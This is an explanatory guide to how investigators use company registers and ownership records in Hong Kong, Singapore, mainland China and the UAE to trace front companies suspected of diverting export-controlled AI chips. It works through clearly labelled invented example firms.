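# Tracing suspected AI chip procurement fronts through company registers and ownership records

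## Why investigators of chip smuggling read company registers

A company register is an official list of the companies formed under a country's law. It typically gives each company's name, number, date of formation and address, and the names of at least some of the people who run it. Some registers also list shareholders. Banks and suppliers use registers to check whom they are dealing with. Journalists, researchers and export-control officials use them to learn who owns or runs the little-known trading firms that buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and whether any of those firms is buying for someone in China who is barred by American law from buying them directly.

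The restrictions date from 7 October 2022. On that day, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recounts in a later rule, the bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them. An exporter needs a licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and the US refuses such licences by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks through public records. The default has softened a little. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, among them the H200 from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips at issue. Exporters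 still need the licence, but a recent Nvidia chip in a Chinese server room is no longer contraband by definition. Commerce also keeps the Entity List, a list of parties to which controlled exports need a licence that it usually refuses. (A rule to extend the restrictions to companies that listed parties own is on hold until 10 January 2027.)

A laboratory in China that cannot get a licensed chip can have a company elsewhere place the order. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, quotes a defence lawyer on the typical pattern, in which the goods leave the United States for a third country and someone there sends them on to China or Russia. Export-control specialists call this diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. Scarcity makes diversion profitable, and for years the usual third countries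 in Southeast Asia were largely exempt from the licence requirement. A rule of 19 November 2026 extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a licence application only gives officials the buyer's name, and someone still has to work out who that buyer is.

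### One invented trading firm

Suppose a company called Tidewell Trading Pte. Ltd. appears in Singapore and orders forty servers full of restricted Nvidia chips. This example is fictional, but its details are ordinary.

The man who wanted the company paid a corporate service provider to fill in the forms. Such businesses form companies and supply them with addresses, secretaries and sometimes directors. The provider let Tidewell use its own office as an address, and one of its employees, Ms Koh, became the director. Koh is a nominee, meaning that she holds the position on behalf of someone else. Shareholders can be nominees too. Tidewell's only shareholder on file is Mr Lau, which makes him the legal owner, the shareholder named in the company's records. But he holds the shares for a former colleague, Mr Ren, who put up the money, takes the profits and tells Lau how to vote. Ren is the beneficial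 owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who is listed as a shareholder.

The forty servers are for a university laboratory in China, not for any of these people. The laboratory is the end user, the party that finally receives and uses the chips. It owns no part of Tidewell, and its staff may never have heard of Ren.

Shell companies and front companies are different things, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. A shell company is a registered company with little or no staff, premises or trade. Tidewell fits this definition, as do many lawful companies that exist to hold a building, a patent or a stake in a joint venture. A front company buys goods in its own name to hide the party that will use them. Tidewell is also a front if its order is meant to hide the laboratory's involvement. A busy electronics wholesaler with fifty employees could act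 as a front for a single order without being a shell. An investigator can partly check whether a company is a shell from filings and a visit to its address, but registers don't record whether it is a front.

Little of Tidewell's set-up is improper in itself. Small businesses use service providers' addresses because offices cost money. Foreign owners appoint local directors. A wealthy family may put shares in someone else's name for privacy. Many honest firms share the features that make Tidewell look suspicious, so an investigator who starts from those features alone will mostly find honest firms.

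### From a company name to the user of the chips

Investigators use company registers to reason from a named company to the people who run it, then to the people who control it, and finally to the user of the chips.

The investigator starts with a name from an invoice, a customs entry or a tip, and looks for the matching registration. Registers are most useful at this step, because they can show that the company exists, when it was formed and under what number. The investigator can still pick the wrong company, since unrelated companies in different countries can share a name and a Chinese name can have several English spellings. A registration number on the shipping papers identifies the right one, but the papers often don't include it.

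The register correctly lists Ms Koh as the company's director, but that is almost useless for finding Ren, because Koh signs what her employer's client asks her to sign.

It is harder to find out who controls Tidewell. Where shareholder records are public, the register lists Lau. Ren's name appears only if the law requires companies to report their beneficial owners, the reader has access to those reports, and Tidewell reported truthfully. If any of these conditions is not met, the search can stop at Lau.

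A company register does not directly show who uses the chips, because it records companies rather than goods. To trace the chips to the laboratory using them, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a shipping record, a tender notice, a serial number, a bank transfer, a message or a witness.

Doubt also accumulates with each step. Say an investigator is 95% sure of having found the right Tidewell, 80% sure, given that, that Ren controls it, and 50% sure, given both, that Ren's servers went to the laboratory. (The figures, like the firm, are invented.) The whole story then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%, even though no single link is below 50%. Better filings would barely help, because certainty about the first two links would raise the total only to 50%. Evidence about the goods themselves would help a lot, and might not depend on the earlier links.

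The main reason to keep ownership and use apart is that ownership does not show where a chip is. Even if Ren turns out to be a Chinese businessman with an address in Shenzhen, the forty servers may be running in a Singapore data centre. A headline about a "China-linked" buyer would then be correct, but it would not show whether anyone had diverted the servers.

The opposite error is probably more dangerous for enforcement. Suppose no Ren exists, and Tidewell belongs outright to a Singaporean with no Chinese connections who sells to anyone who pays. A search of the register would find nothing suspicious, but the servers would still go to the laboratory. Suppliers do not need to share an owner with their customers. The Wire China reviewed Chinese procurement records and found at least 23 Chinese companies, all on Nvidia's own list of partners, that had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers on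 the Entity List. These suppliers and buyers were linked by contracts, which a shareholder list would not reveal. However, the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

A company in China can use chips it never receives by renting computing power over a network from a data centre abroad. The November 2026 rule also covers this. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. In most suspected diversion, the owner is a clue to who uses the chips, but under this rule the location of the customer's ultimate parent helps decide whether the exporter needs a licence.

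Investigators read company registers, even though the registers don't cover the step that matters most, mostly because they are cheap, dated and official, and because they supply names to search for in other records. In one case in the C4ADS fact sheet, a Chinese procurement document showed that a company called Unigroup Guoxin had won a contract to supply a research institute under China's industry ministry. The contract included four Nvidia A100 chips, a model restricted since October 2022. Corporate records, which C4ADS took from a commercial database, showed that Unigroup Guoxin is a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with links to the state. That connection gives investigators a lead to follow, but it does not show how the supplier meant to get the chips or whether they ever arrived.

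### Kinds of evidence and levels of claim

Investigators work from official filings, and how useful these are depends on what each jurisdiction requires companies to disclose. Link analysis of the filings connects companies that share an address, a director or a phone number. It finds connections that no single filing shows, but also many coincidences, since a service provider may give one address to hundreds of clients.

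Investigators can then either map a whole network or follow one company through every filing in every country where it has a branch or a parent, which takes months but lets them check one document against another. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to map a network of 374 companies, including shell companies. In a network that large, each company was probably checked less thoroughly. WireScreen also has a commercial interest in the method, which relies on the kind of data it sells about Chinese companies.

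Court cases provide evidence that registers lack, such as private messages, bank records and sworn testimony. They also make it possible to check what a register search would have found at the time. Experiments and official reviews examine how easily a person can obtain a company and keep the true owner's name off the record.

Claims from all these sources reach the public in much the same tone, but they differ greatly in how firmly they are established. Four levels are enough to sort them.

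A claim is *recorded* if it appears in a filing, such as "Lau holds all the shares in Tidewell." The filing shows that someone made the statement, not that it is true. A claim is *inferred* if an investigator concludes it from records that do not state it, for instance that Ren controls Tidewell because Ren's phone number appears on its forms. It is *alleged* if a prosecutor or another accuser asserts it in a formal accusation, such as an indictment charging that Ren bought the servers for the laboratory. Prosecutors may have seen far more evidence than any journalist, but no court has yet tested what they say. A claim is *proved* once a court has found it true, by a verdict, a guilty plea that the judge accepts or a judgment, but only as far as the finding extends, so a conviction of Ren would prove nothing about Koh.

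The levels show who has vouched for a claim and what sort of test it has passed. They don't quite rank claims by probability, because a careful inference from three independent filings can be more likely to be true than a thin allegation, and a recorded fact can be a lie. Who vouched for a claim and how it was tested matter in this field because most of the companies and people whom investigators name have not been convicted of anything. Some are not even the subject of an allegation. For example, when the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in November that they were investigating Megaspeed, a large Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips, they referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

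### The size of the trade

Public documents reveal very little of the smuggling. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) published an analysis of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It put Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion, but that figure measures the company's purchases rather than diverted goods.

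C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the flow. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is wide, as expected for a hidden trade, but even the low end is thousands of times the 56 chips in the university contracts. Differences in period and unit cannot explain a gap that large. The evidence for the low end came largely from indictments and investigative reporting.

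American prosecutions involve correspondingly large sums. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced an October 2026 indictment of the owner of a single California company. In another case, Gerut reports, prosecutors allege a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Supermicro to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The Supermicro co-founder they charged has pleaded not guilty.

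## What the Hong Kong and Singapore company registers disclose

Anyone with a credit card can look up a private company in Hong Kong or Singapore and read the names of its directors and shareholders within minutes. Neither register shows the public a company's beneficial owners, although both places require most companies to identify and record them.

Besides names, Hong Kong filings often contain a company's phone number, but the public can no longer see a director's full identity number. Singapore still sells identity numbers, and since 2025 it has marked which directors and shareholders are nominees.

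### Hong Kong filings and their prices

Anyone can search the online portal of Hong Kong's Companies Registry without an account. Four searches are free, according to the Companies Registry's *How to Obtain Company Information* (2025). The name search gives a company's date of formation, type and former names, and it includes dissolved companies. The document index lists everything the company has filed, with dates. The charges index lists registered charges, the public records of assets the company has pledged to creditors. The fourth search covers people and companies that a court has disqualified from acting as directors. Only subscribers, who pay HK$500 a year, can search for a word in the middle of a company's name, so everyone else has to know how the name begins.

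Hong Kong's Companies Registry sells a report for HK$22 (a little under US$3) that lists a company's registered address, share capital, current directors, shareholders and secretary (the officer or firm that handles official filings). It also sells the filings themselves. The Registry's *Major Fees under the Companies Ordinance* lists the price of a download without an account as HK$18 for an annual return or incorporation form, HK$23 for a document about a charge and HK$10 for most other filings, such as a notice that a director has changed.

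The annual return usually gives the most useful information for its price. A private company must deliver one within 42 days of each anniversary of its formation. The Companies Registry's *Annual Return* (2025) is a specimen for a made-up firm, Great Rich Success Limited. It lists every shareholder's name, address and holding, and every director's name in Chinese and English, with space for aliases and former names. It also includes the company's email address and phone number, though a company can leave these blank. The firm that delivered the form gives its address, phone number, email and file reference on the first page, and the secretary gives a licence number later in the form. These details can identify the corporate service provider even if the company has its own office. Private companies don't file accounts with the return, so it doesn't show how much the company buys or sells.

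Shareholder data can be more than a year out of date. According to the Companies Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the HK$22 report takes a private company's shareholders from its incorporation form, its annual returns and its returns of allotment, which a company files when it issues new shares. A sale of existing shares appears in none of these until the next annual return. Someone who sells the day after an anniversary of the company's incorporation can therefore stay on the public list for a year plus 42 days, while a shipment of servers takes weeks. If the company files late, the seller stays there longer, and the highest late fee is only HK$3,480, although the company also risks prosecution. Changes of director reach the register sooner because the company has to file a separate notice for each one.

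The free charges index gives a short description of each charge and its dates. The underlying document normally names the lender and describes the pledged assets. If a lender financed a purchase of servers, that document may be the only filing that mentions the servers.

Since 27 December 2023, the Registry has identified companies by their business registration number, according to Sovereign, a corporate service provider. Earlier filings use the Registry's own number, so an investigator has to match the two before concluding that an old record belongs to a different firm.

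### The 2023 inspection rules and the controllers register

Until October 2022, Hong Kong filings generally showed a director's home address and full identity number. The Companies Registry ended this in phases, which it describes in *Commencement of Phase 3 of New Inspection Regime* (2023). Documents filed since 24 October 2022 instead show the public a correspondence address, which can be the company's office, and part of the identity number. Since the last phase began on 27 December 2023, people have been able to apply under section 49 of the Companies Ordinance to have home addresses and full identity numbers withheld from older documents. If the Registry approves, it removes these details from the scanned copy. Older filings for which nobody has applied still show them.

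The loss of home addresses probably hurts investigators more than the loss of full identity numbers. The register still shows the letter or letters and first three digits of a Hong Kong identity card number, which is normally enough to tell apart two directors with the same name. The Companies Registry says that two people rarely share both a full name and a partial number, and it shows extra digits when they do. The address rules cover directors and secretaries but not shareholders, so a director who also owns shares may still have given a home address in the list of shareholders.

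Those who can apply to see information withheld from the public include the person concerned, other shareholders in that person's company, liquidators, bankruptcy trustees, public officials, practising lawyers and accountants, banks, and certain other regulated businesses. Officials and professionals can apply only if they need the information for their work, and a lawyer, accountant or bank pays HK$10 for each person they ask about. The list has no category for journalists, researchers, or server manufacturers that want to check a customer.

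Beneficial owners are recorded separately, in a significant controllers register that the Companies Ordinance has required almost every company formed in Hong Kong, except listed ones, to keep since March 2018. It lists anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The company keeps the register, often at its service provider's office, and does not file it with the Registry. Hong Kong law enforcement officers may demand to inspect it, but the public may not. When officers make a demand, the company, or at least its provider, learns that officials are interested.

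### A Hong Kong search from start to finish

Suppose a shipping record shows that Tidewell, the invented Singapore firm with the forty servers, sent them on to Larkmoor Components Limited, also an invented company, in Hong Kong. An investigator without an account looks up Larkmoor in late 2026.

1. The name search (free) shows that Larkmoor dates from 9 March 2021, is still live, and traded as Bright Sluice Technology Limited until June 2023.
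2. The document and charges indexes (free) list five annual returns, a change of director in July 2023 and no charges. They also list a notice from last week that the Registry is still processing, so nobody can buy a copy yet.
3. The company report (HK$22) names Ms Fung as the only director. The only shareholder is Corran Holdings, a company in the British Virgin Islands.
4. The 2026 annual return (HK$18) adds a phone number, part of Fung's identity number and the contact details of the service provider that filed the form.
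5. The 2024 annual return (HK$18) has a note that Mr Guo transferred all 10,000 shares to Corran on 3 July 2023.
6. The incorporation form from 2021 (HK$18) names Guo as founder and first director. It gives his home address in Shenzhen and his full passport number, because he has never applied to withhold them.
7. A search of the directors index for Guo (HK$22) finds two other Hong Kong companies that he directs now. It doesn't cover companies he has left.

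The search costs HK$98, or less than US$13. The investigator has the recorded former and current owners, but the register does not identify who ultimately owns Corran, and none of the filings mentions the servers. Guo may have moved his shares into an offshore company and still run the business, or he may have sold it. Larkmoor's significant controllers register should show which, if the company filled it in truthfully, but the investigator can't see it.

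The best lead came from the oldest document. If Guo had formed Larkmoor two years later, the public copy would have shown only a correspondence address and a partial passport number.

### The Singapore business profile

The Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) runs Singapore's register through the Bizfile website. A free search gives a company's status and registered address. The main paid document is the business profile, which costs S$5.50. According to ACRA's *Buying a Business Profile via Bizfile* (2025), buyers don't need to log in and normally get the document by email within fifteen minutes.

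A Singapore business profile contains much of what an investigator in Hong Kong has to assemble from several documents. ACRA's official sample, *Business Profile (Company) of ABC COMPANY PTE. LTD*, has fields for the company's former name, the date of its current address, its line of business, its auditor and its share capital. It lists officers with their appointment dates and shareholders with the size of their holdings. It also has fields for the amount secured by each charge and the creditor's name, details that an investigator in Hong Kong may have to buy another document to find.

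Officers and shareholders appear with their nationality and full identity number. Under ACRA's *Data policy statement*, the public sees a person's contact address, or their home address if there is no valid contact address.

A person's past appointments are much easier to trace in Singapore than in Hong Kong. For S$33, Singapore's register sells a profile of one individual that lists current appointments, past appointments and shareholdings (ACRA, *Buying a People Profile via Bizfile*, 2025). Hong Kong's directors index covers only current posts, so an investigator has to guess which companies a person has left and then open those companies' old filings one at a time.

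Singapore's shareholder data should also be more current. Companies must report changes within 14 days, according to ACRA's *Company registers*, compared with up to thirteen months in Hong Kong. Since January 2016, ACRA has kept the register of members (shareholders) for every private company. An entry is prima facie evidence, so a court accepts it unless someone shows that it is wrong. But the register may be incomplete for a company that has not supplied all its information. A copy costs S$20.

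Filed accounts are public in Singapore, and ACRA sells a S$50 report with key figures for up to three years. But the firms of most interest here often have no accounts on file, because a solvent "exempt private company" does not have to file them. An exempt private company has at most twenty shareholders, none of which is a company, so a small trading firm with one individual shareholder qualifies.

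### Controllers and nominees in Singapore

Singapore calls beneficial owners registrable controllers. Under ACRA's *Registers of Registrable Controllers Guidance for Companies* (2025), this means anyone with an interest in more than 25% of the company's shares, or with significant influence or control over the company regardless of shareholding. If four partners each held exactly 25% of the shares, none would meet the share test, but any who actually ran the company would still be a controller. Another ACRA page mentions a 5% threshold, but the guidance uses it only to determine which shareholders the company must ask about its controllers each year.

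An entry in this register may not name an owner. A company that cannot identify its controller enters its chief executive or the director with executive control instead. If a controller doesn't reply to the company's notice, the company enters the details it already has and notes that the person has not confirmed them.

Companies have had to file these entries with ACRA since July 2020. Company officers, service providers and law enforcement agencies can see them, according to ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*. Ordinary shareholders cannot, and the public can neither view nor buy them. Unlike Hong Kong's officials, Singapore's can look up a controller in a central database without first approaching the company.

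Singapore companies have kept private lists of nominee directors since 2017 and of nominee shareholders since 2022. The 2025 reform required them to file these lists with ACRA as well from 16 June 2025, and existing companies had until the end of that year to do so, according to ACRA's *Central Registers of Nominee Directors and Nominee Shareholders*. New companies file the information when they register. A company's business profile now shows "ND" next to a nominee director's name and "NS" next to a nominee shareholder's.

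The public still can't see who is behind the nominee. ACRA's *Filing with the Central ROND & RONS* lists the nominator's identity, the date of the nomination and all past arrangements as private. A reader of Tidewell's profile would learn that Ms Koh is a nominee, but not for whom. Previously, a reader could only guess that she was one, perhaps because she was a director of a hundred other companies.

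A company whose profile has no mark may still have nominees. It may be exempt, as listed companies, financial institutions and their wholly owned subsidiaries generally are, or it may have failed to file, which carries a fine of up to S$25,000. The mark also disappears when a nominee arrangement ends, and ACRA does not sell the history, so an investigator who first buys the profile a year after a suspicious order could miss someone who was a nominee at the time. Bizfile's people search doesn't show the marks either, so an investigator can't use it to list the companies for which Koh is a nominee.

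### A search for Tidewell

If Tidewell was formed in March 2025, the free search would show that the company is live and give its address, which is the service provider's office. Its registration number would begin with 2025, the year of formation.

The business profile, which costs S$5.50, lists Koh as the only director, marked ND, and Mr Lau as the only shareholder, marked NS. Tidewell's paid-up capital is S$1,000. ACRA advises people to compare that figure with the size of the deal they are considering, and S$1,000 is tiny for a firm that orders servers worth millions of dollars. But a trader whose customers pay in advance doesn't need much capital, so the low figure is only a reason to keep looking.

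Koh's personal profile (S$33) lists 160 directorships and leads only back to the service provider. Lau's profile (also S$33) lists no other current company, but it shows that he was a director of a Singapore electronics distributor until 2023. That firm's register of directors (S$20) names four people who served alongside him, including Mr Ren.

For S$91.50, more than five times the cost of the Hong Kong search, the investigator has Ren's name, but only as one of four former colleagues. Nothing in the public record singles Ren out, and Lau could just as well be acting for a cousin who has never been a company director. If Tidewell filed honestly, ACRA has recorded Ren as both Lau's nominator and the company's controller, in entries that Singapore's police can read but the investigator can't.

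### What old filings preserve

An investigator usually needs to know who owned a company on the day it ordered the chips, since the owner may have changed. Hong Kong's annual returns can often be used to work out who the owner was. In the examples in its *Annual Return (Form NAR1)*, the Companies Registry tells companies to note every share transfer since the previous return, with its date, and any change in a shareholder's name.

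The specimen for Great Rich Success lists Lee Fung Ying with 1,500 of the company's 10,000 shares in May 2025 and Zhou Nian Wang with 3,500. A note records that Lee transferred 1,000 shares to Zhou on 11 April, so each held 2,500 the day before. The transfer raised Zhou's stake from exactly 25% to 35%, which put it above the 25% threshold for the significant controllers register. The current list of shareholders alone does not show this change.

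Old filings can also date from before anyone had a reason to hide. A founder may register an ordinary electronics business with a personal phone number and home address, and bring in nominees years later when restricted chips become profitable. Replacing the director changes the current entry but leaves the earlier forms on file. In Singapore, ACRA sells copies of past filings for S$11, or S$26 with attachments. The selection has been incomplete since ACRA introduced a new version of Bizfile in December 2024. Four months later, ACRA's *Information products available in Bizfile iShop* (2025) listed copies of new registrations, annual returns and charges, with other types of filing to follow.

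Both registers can lose details over time. In Hong Kong, a director can have an address withheld from a return that has already been filed, so a later copy of a 2019 return may omit an address that an earlier copy showed. In Singapore, the profile of a closed company no longer includes its address. A front company may exist for only a few months, so it is worth saving a dated copy of every document at the first search.

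The table covers ordinary private companies. "Restricted" means that the information exists but only officials or certain other people, such as company officers or lawyers, can see it.

| Field | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Status and former names | Public | Public |
| Registered address | Public | Public while the company is live |
| Current directors and shareholders | Public | Public |
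| A person's past directorships | Public, but only through each company's old filings | Public, in one search |
| Directors' home addresses | Restricted since October 2022; many older filings still public | Restricted if there is a valid contact address, otherwise public |
| Full identity numbers | Restricted since October 2022; part of the number public | Public |
| Company phone number | Public if the company gives one | Not in the business profile |
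| Accounts | Not collected with the annual return | Public, but many small firms need not file |
| Registered charges | Public | Public |
| Nominee status | Not collected in the annual return | Public while the arrangement lasts |
| Person behind the nominee | Not collected in the annual return | Restricted |
| Beneficial owner | Restricted; the company keeps the record | Restricted; ACRA also has a copy |
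| End user of goods | Not collected | Not collected |

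## What mainland Chinese and UAE records and commercial databases disclose

The Hong Kong search for Larkmoor, the invented company that received Tidewell's servers, showed that its founder, Mr Guo, has a home address in Shenzhen. To find out what else he owns, the investigator has to search in mainland China. The official register there is free, and it can show details about a small trading firm that the Hong Kong and Singapore registers don't, such as how many staff the firm insures. If the servers had gone through Dubai, the investigator would probably have found little more than a licence number.

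Many investigators start instead with a commercial aggregator, a private database that copies, links and resells registry records. An aggregator can list every mainland company with a Mr Guo as a shareholder, but it may have confused different people with that name.

### The Chinese national register

The National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System is a government website covering companies in every mainland province. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) requires the registration authority to publish on it each company's name, address, registered capital and business scope, and the names of its legal representative and shareholders.

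The legal representative is a director or manager who can act for the company, and the company bears the legal consequences of what that person does in its name. In a small firm this is often the owner, but it could be an employee or a cousin of the owner. The law makes only the person's name public, so readers lack the identity number they would have in Singapore to distinguish people with the same name.

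The register lists all the shareholders of a limited liability company, which can have at most 50 and is the usual choice for a small trader. For a joint-stock company, it lists only the promoters, the people or firms that founded it. Investors who came in later may be missing, although a company listed on a stock exchange must disclose its large shareholders there.

A limited liability company's registered capital is the amount its shareholders have promised to pay in, and the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Implementation of Company Registration Administration* (2024) give them five years to do so. Some companies formed before July 2024 have until 2032. A firm with registered capital of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) may therefore have received none of it yet. The company must also publish the amount paid and the payment date, which is a better guide to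 whether it could afford a room full of servers.

Company names cause trouble too, because the English name on a Chinese firm's invoices may be a loose translation or just a brand. The unified social credit code largely solves this, since each company has its own code, which is on its business licence and stays on file after the company closes. An investigator who has only an English name must find the code first. *The WireScreen Investigative Playbook* (2026), by WireScreen co-founder David Barboza, makes this the first step in checking a group of Chinese suppliers, many of which had websites only in English.

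A limited liability company must also publish any transfer of shares on the register within 20 working days, so its shareholder list should be more current than a Hong Kong company's. The State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)* (2024) give the authorities the same period to publish penalties, mortgages on movable property and pledges of shares. A share pledge gives a lender a claim on an owner's stake, so a pledge record can show who has been financing that owner.

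Companies supply much of this information themselves. The fine for false disclosure is normally at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), or 200,000 yuan in serious cases, which is small compared with the price of a server full of restricted chips. Some information may also be deliberately withheld, since anything involving state secrets or national security needs official approval before publication. Such gaps are probably most likely for military suppliers, which are among the companies investigators most want to read about.

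### Annual reports

Chinese companies also file an annual report, which the public can read on the same website. The original 2014 version of the State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Publicity*, revised in 2024, required the report to show a postal address, phone number and email address, any websites or online shops, and the company's investments in other firms. The company also had to report its sales, profits, assets and taxes, but could hide these from the public.

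Starting with their annual reports for 2016, companies have also had to publish how many people they enrol in social insurance, according to a joint notice by three Chinese agencies on social insurance and statistics in annual reports (2016). A firm that has no insured staff but orders millions of dollars' worth of servers may well be a shell company, though it may instead employ its people through a sister company or fail to insure them.

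Suppose Guo is the legal representative of Shenzhen Ashlake Electronics, another invented firm. Its latest annual report shows two insured employees and the same phone number as Larkmoor's annual return in Hong Kong. The shared number is a good lead, although an accountant who files for both companies could have put it on both forms.

The main weakness of annual reports is their timing. Companies generally file between 1 January and 30 June for the previous year, according to the Xinyang government's guide to company data filing (2026). A company formed in January 2026 therefore doesn't have to file its first report until June 2027, and a front company could open, buy its chips and close before then. Some places are trying a different schedule. In Shenzhen, many companies report within two months of the anniversary of their formation, according to the Shenzhen market regulator's notice on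 annual reports for 2024.

The authorities can also put a company that fails to file an annual report on a public list of businesses with "abnormal operations" and fine it up to 10,000 yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *FAQs on annual report submission for foreign-invested enterprises* (2025). Companies can also be listed because officials could not reach them at their registered address, which is more useful to an investigator than a missed deadline. If a company corrects an annual report, the 2014 rules require the site to show both versions, so a replaced phone number may still be visible.

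### Beneficial owners in mainland China

China began collecting beneficial owners' names on 1 November 2024 under the People's Bank of China and State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of Beneficial Owner Information* (2024). New companies file the names when they register, and existing companies had until 1 November 2025.

The Chinese test covers anyone who ultimately owns at least 25% of the company, has a right to at least 25% of its profits or votes, or actually controls it, alone or with others. If nobody meets the test, the company names whoever manages it day to day. Unlike in Hong Kong and Singapore, a stake of exactly 25% is enough.

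The two agencies' *Guide to Filing Beneficial Owner Information* (2024) addresses nominees, warning that people may exercise control through relatives, classmates, army comrades, old friends or people from the same home town. In one of its examples, a man holds 70% of a company on paper but has agreed that someone else gets the profits and voting rights from those shares. The company has to file both of them, as well as the shareholder with the other 30%. If Guo held Ashlake's shares for someone else, an honest filing would name that person.

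The public wouldn't see the name, though. In its questions and answers on the measures, the People's Bank of China states that the filings are not public and compares this policy with those of the United States and Singapore. Government bodies can get the data from the central bank when their duties require it. Banks and certain other businesses can query it for checks against money laundering and terrorist financing, but must keep what they learn confidential. Since January 2026, the People's Bank of China's rules on identifying the beneficial owners of financial institutions' customers (2025) have also required banks to take reasonable steps of their own to verify owners.

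Many small firms don't have to name a beneficial owner. A company is exempt if its registered capital is no more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), all its shareholders are individuals, and it promises that nobody else controls or profits from it. A small front company with a nominee shareholder could make that promise falsely. This would be illegal, but even officials would not find the hidden owner's name in the filing.

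State-controlled companies file their legal representative as their beneficial owner, since no individual owns the state's shares. Their public shareholder records are usually more informative than this filing would be, because they can lead to the government body at the top of the ownership chain.

### Following shareholders up to a state fund

An investigator who finds a company among the shareholders looks up that company's own shareholders, and repeats this until the chain reaches a person, a government body, a listed company or a foreign company. The next step depends on the type of owner. Listed companies publish their large shareholders and annual accounts through official disclosure sites. The investigator can look up a Hong Kong shareholder in the Hong Kong register, but public records often don't show who owns a company in the British Virgin Islands.

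Suppose Guo owns 40% of Ashlake, and Redfern Technology owns the other 60%. Stonebridge Holdings owns 70% of Redfern, and a city government's investment fund owns 80% of Stonebridge. (All these firms are invented.) To calculate the fund's indirect stake in Ashlake, the investigator multiplies the stakes along the chain:

60% × 70% × 80% = 33.6%

| Company | Majority shareholder | Shareholder's stake | Fund's share, direct or indirect |
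|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebridge | City fund | 80% | 80% |
| Redfern | Stonebridge | 70% | 56% |
| Ashlake | Redfern | 60% | 33.6% |

The 33.6% is the fund's share of Ashlake's dividends. If Ashlake paid out 100 yuan and every company above it passed on its part in full, Redfern would get 60 yuan, Stonebridge 42 and the fund 33.6.

The fund can control Ashlake even though two thirds of Ashlake's profits go to other people. It has 80% of the votes at Stonebridge, so it can normally choose the people who run Stonebridge. Those people cast 70% of the votes at Redfern, and Redfern's managers cast 60% of the votes at Ashlake. With 51% at each of the three levels, the fund would receive only about 13% of the profits but could still control Ashlake in the same way.

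An investigator also has to find every ownership chain between two parties, because the stakes held through each chain add up. In the official filing guide's example, a person owns 17.5% of a company through one chain and 14% through another. The total of 31.5% is above the 25% threshold, so the person is a beneficial owner, but someone who missed the second chain would have put the stake below it.

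*How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a real ownership chain that ends in an American company. According to WireScreen data that the report uses, China's state-assets commission owns 100% of the aerospace group AVIC and 46.4% of Continental Aerospace Technologies, an engine maker in Alabama. ITIF nevertheless treats the engine maker as under AVIC's control. The 46.4% figure alone can't establish or rule out that control, which depends on who holds the votes at each level of the chain.

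Majority ownership isn't a perfect test of control either. Under the Company Law, a shareholder with less than half the shares still counts as a controlling shareholder if their votes have enough influence on shareholders' decisions. The filing guide describes someone who controls a company with 5% of the shares because other shareholders have agreed to vote the same way. In another of its examples, one partner contributed 1% of the money in a limited partnership but makes all the decisions. Investment funds are often partnerships, so a city could provide nearly all of a fund's money and still leave the decisions to a private manager. Multiplying the stakes would then overstate the city's control.

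Ashlake's chain therefore supports a claim that a city fund probably controls the company. It doesn't show that the city knew about any servers. (Whether a chain like this would count under the suspended US ownership rule is a separate legal question.)

### The UAE's separate registries

The United Arab Emirates has no single register where the public can read every company's filings. Public access depends on the registry, according to Bulleri, Mounir and colleagues (2026) in the legal guide *Corporate Governance 2026*. Basic licence information may be available from official licence search sites and the National Economic Register.

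Each of the seven emirates licenses the companies on its "mainland", which here means everywhere outside the free zones. The National Economic Register, a federal website, combines licence data from different authorities. An entry typically gives a company's trade name, licence number, permitted activities and expiry date. It could confirm that a Dubai firm exists and is licensed to trade in computers, but it probably won't include dated share transfers or old annual returns like Hong Kong's.

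The UAE also has dozens of free zones, business districts with their own licensing authorities. Letters such as FZE or FZCO at the end of a company's name usually indicate a free-zone company, but they don't identify the zone. An investigator with only a name from an invoice may have to search several zones' websites, and two zones may have licensed companies with similar names.

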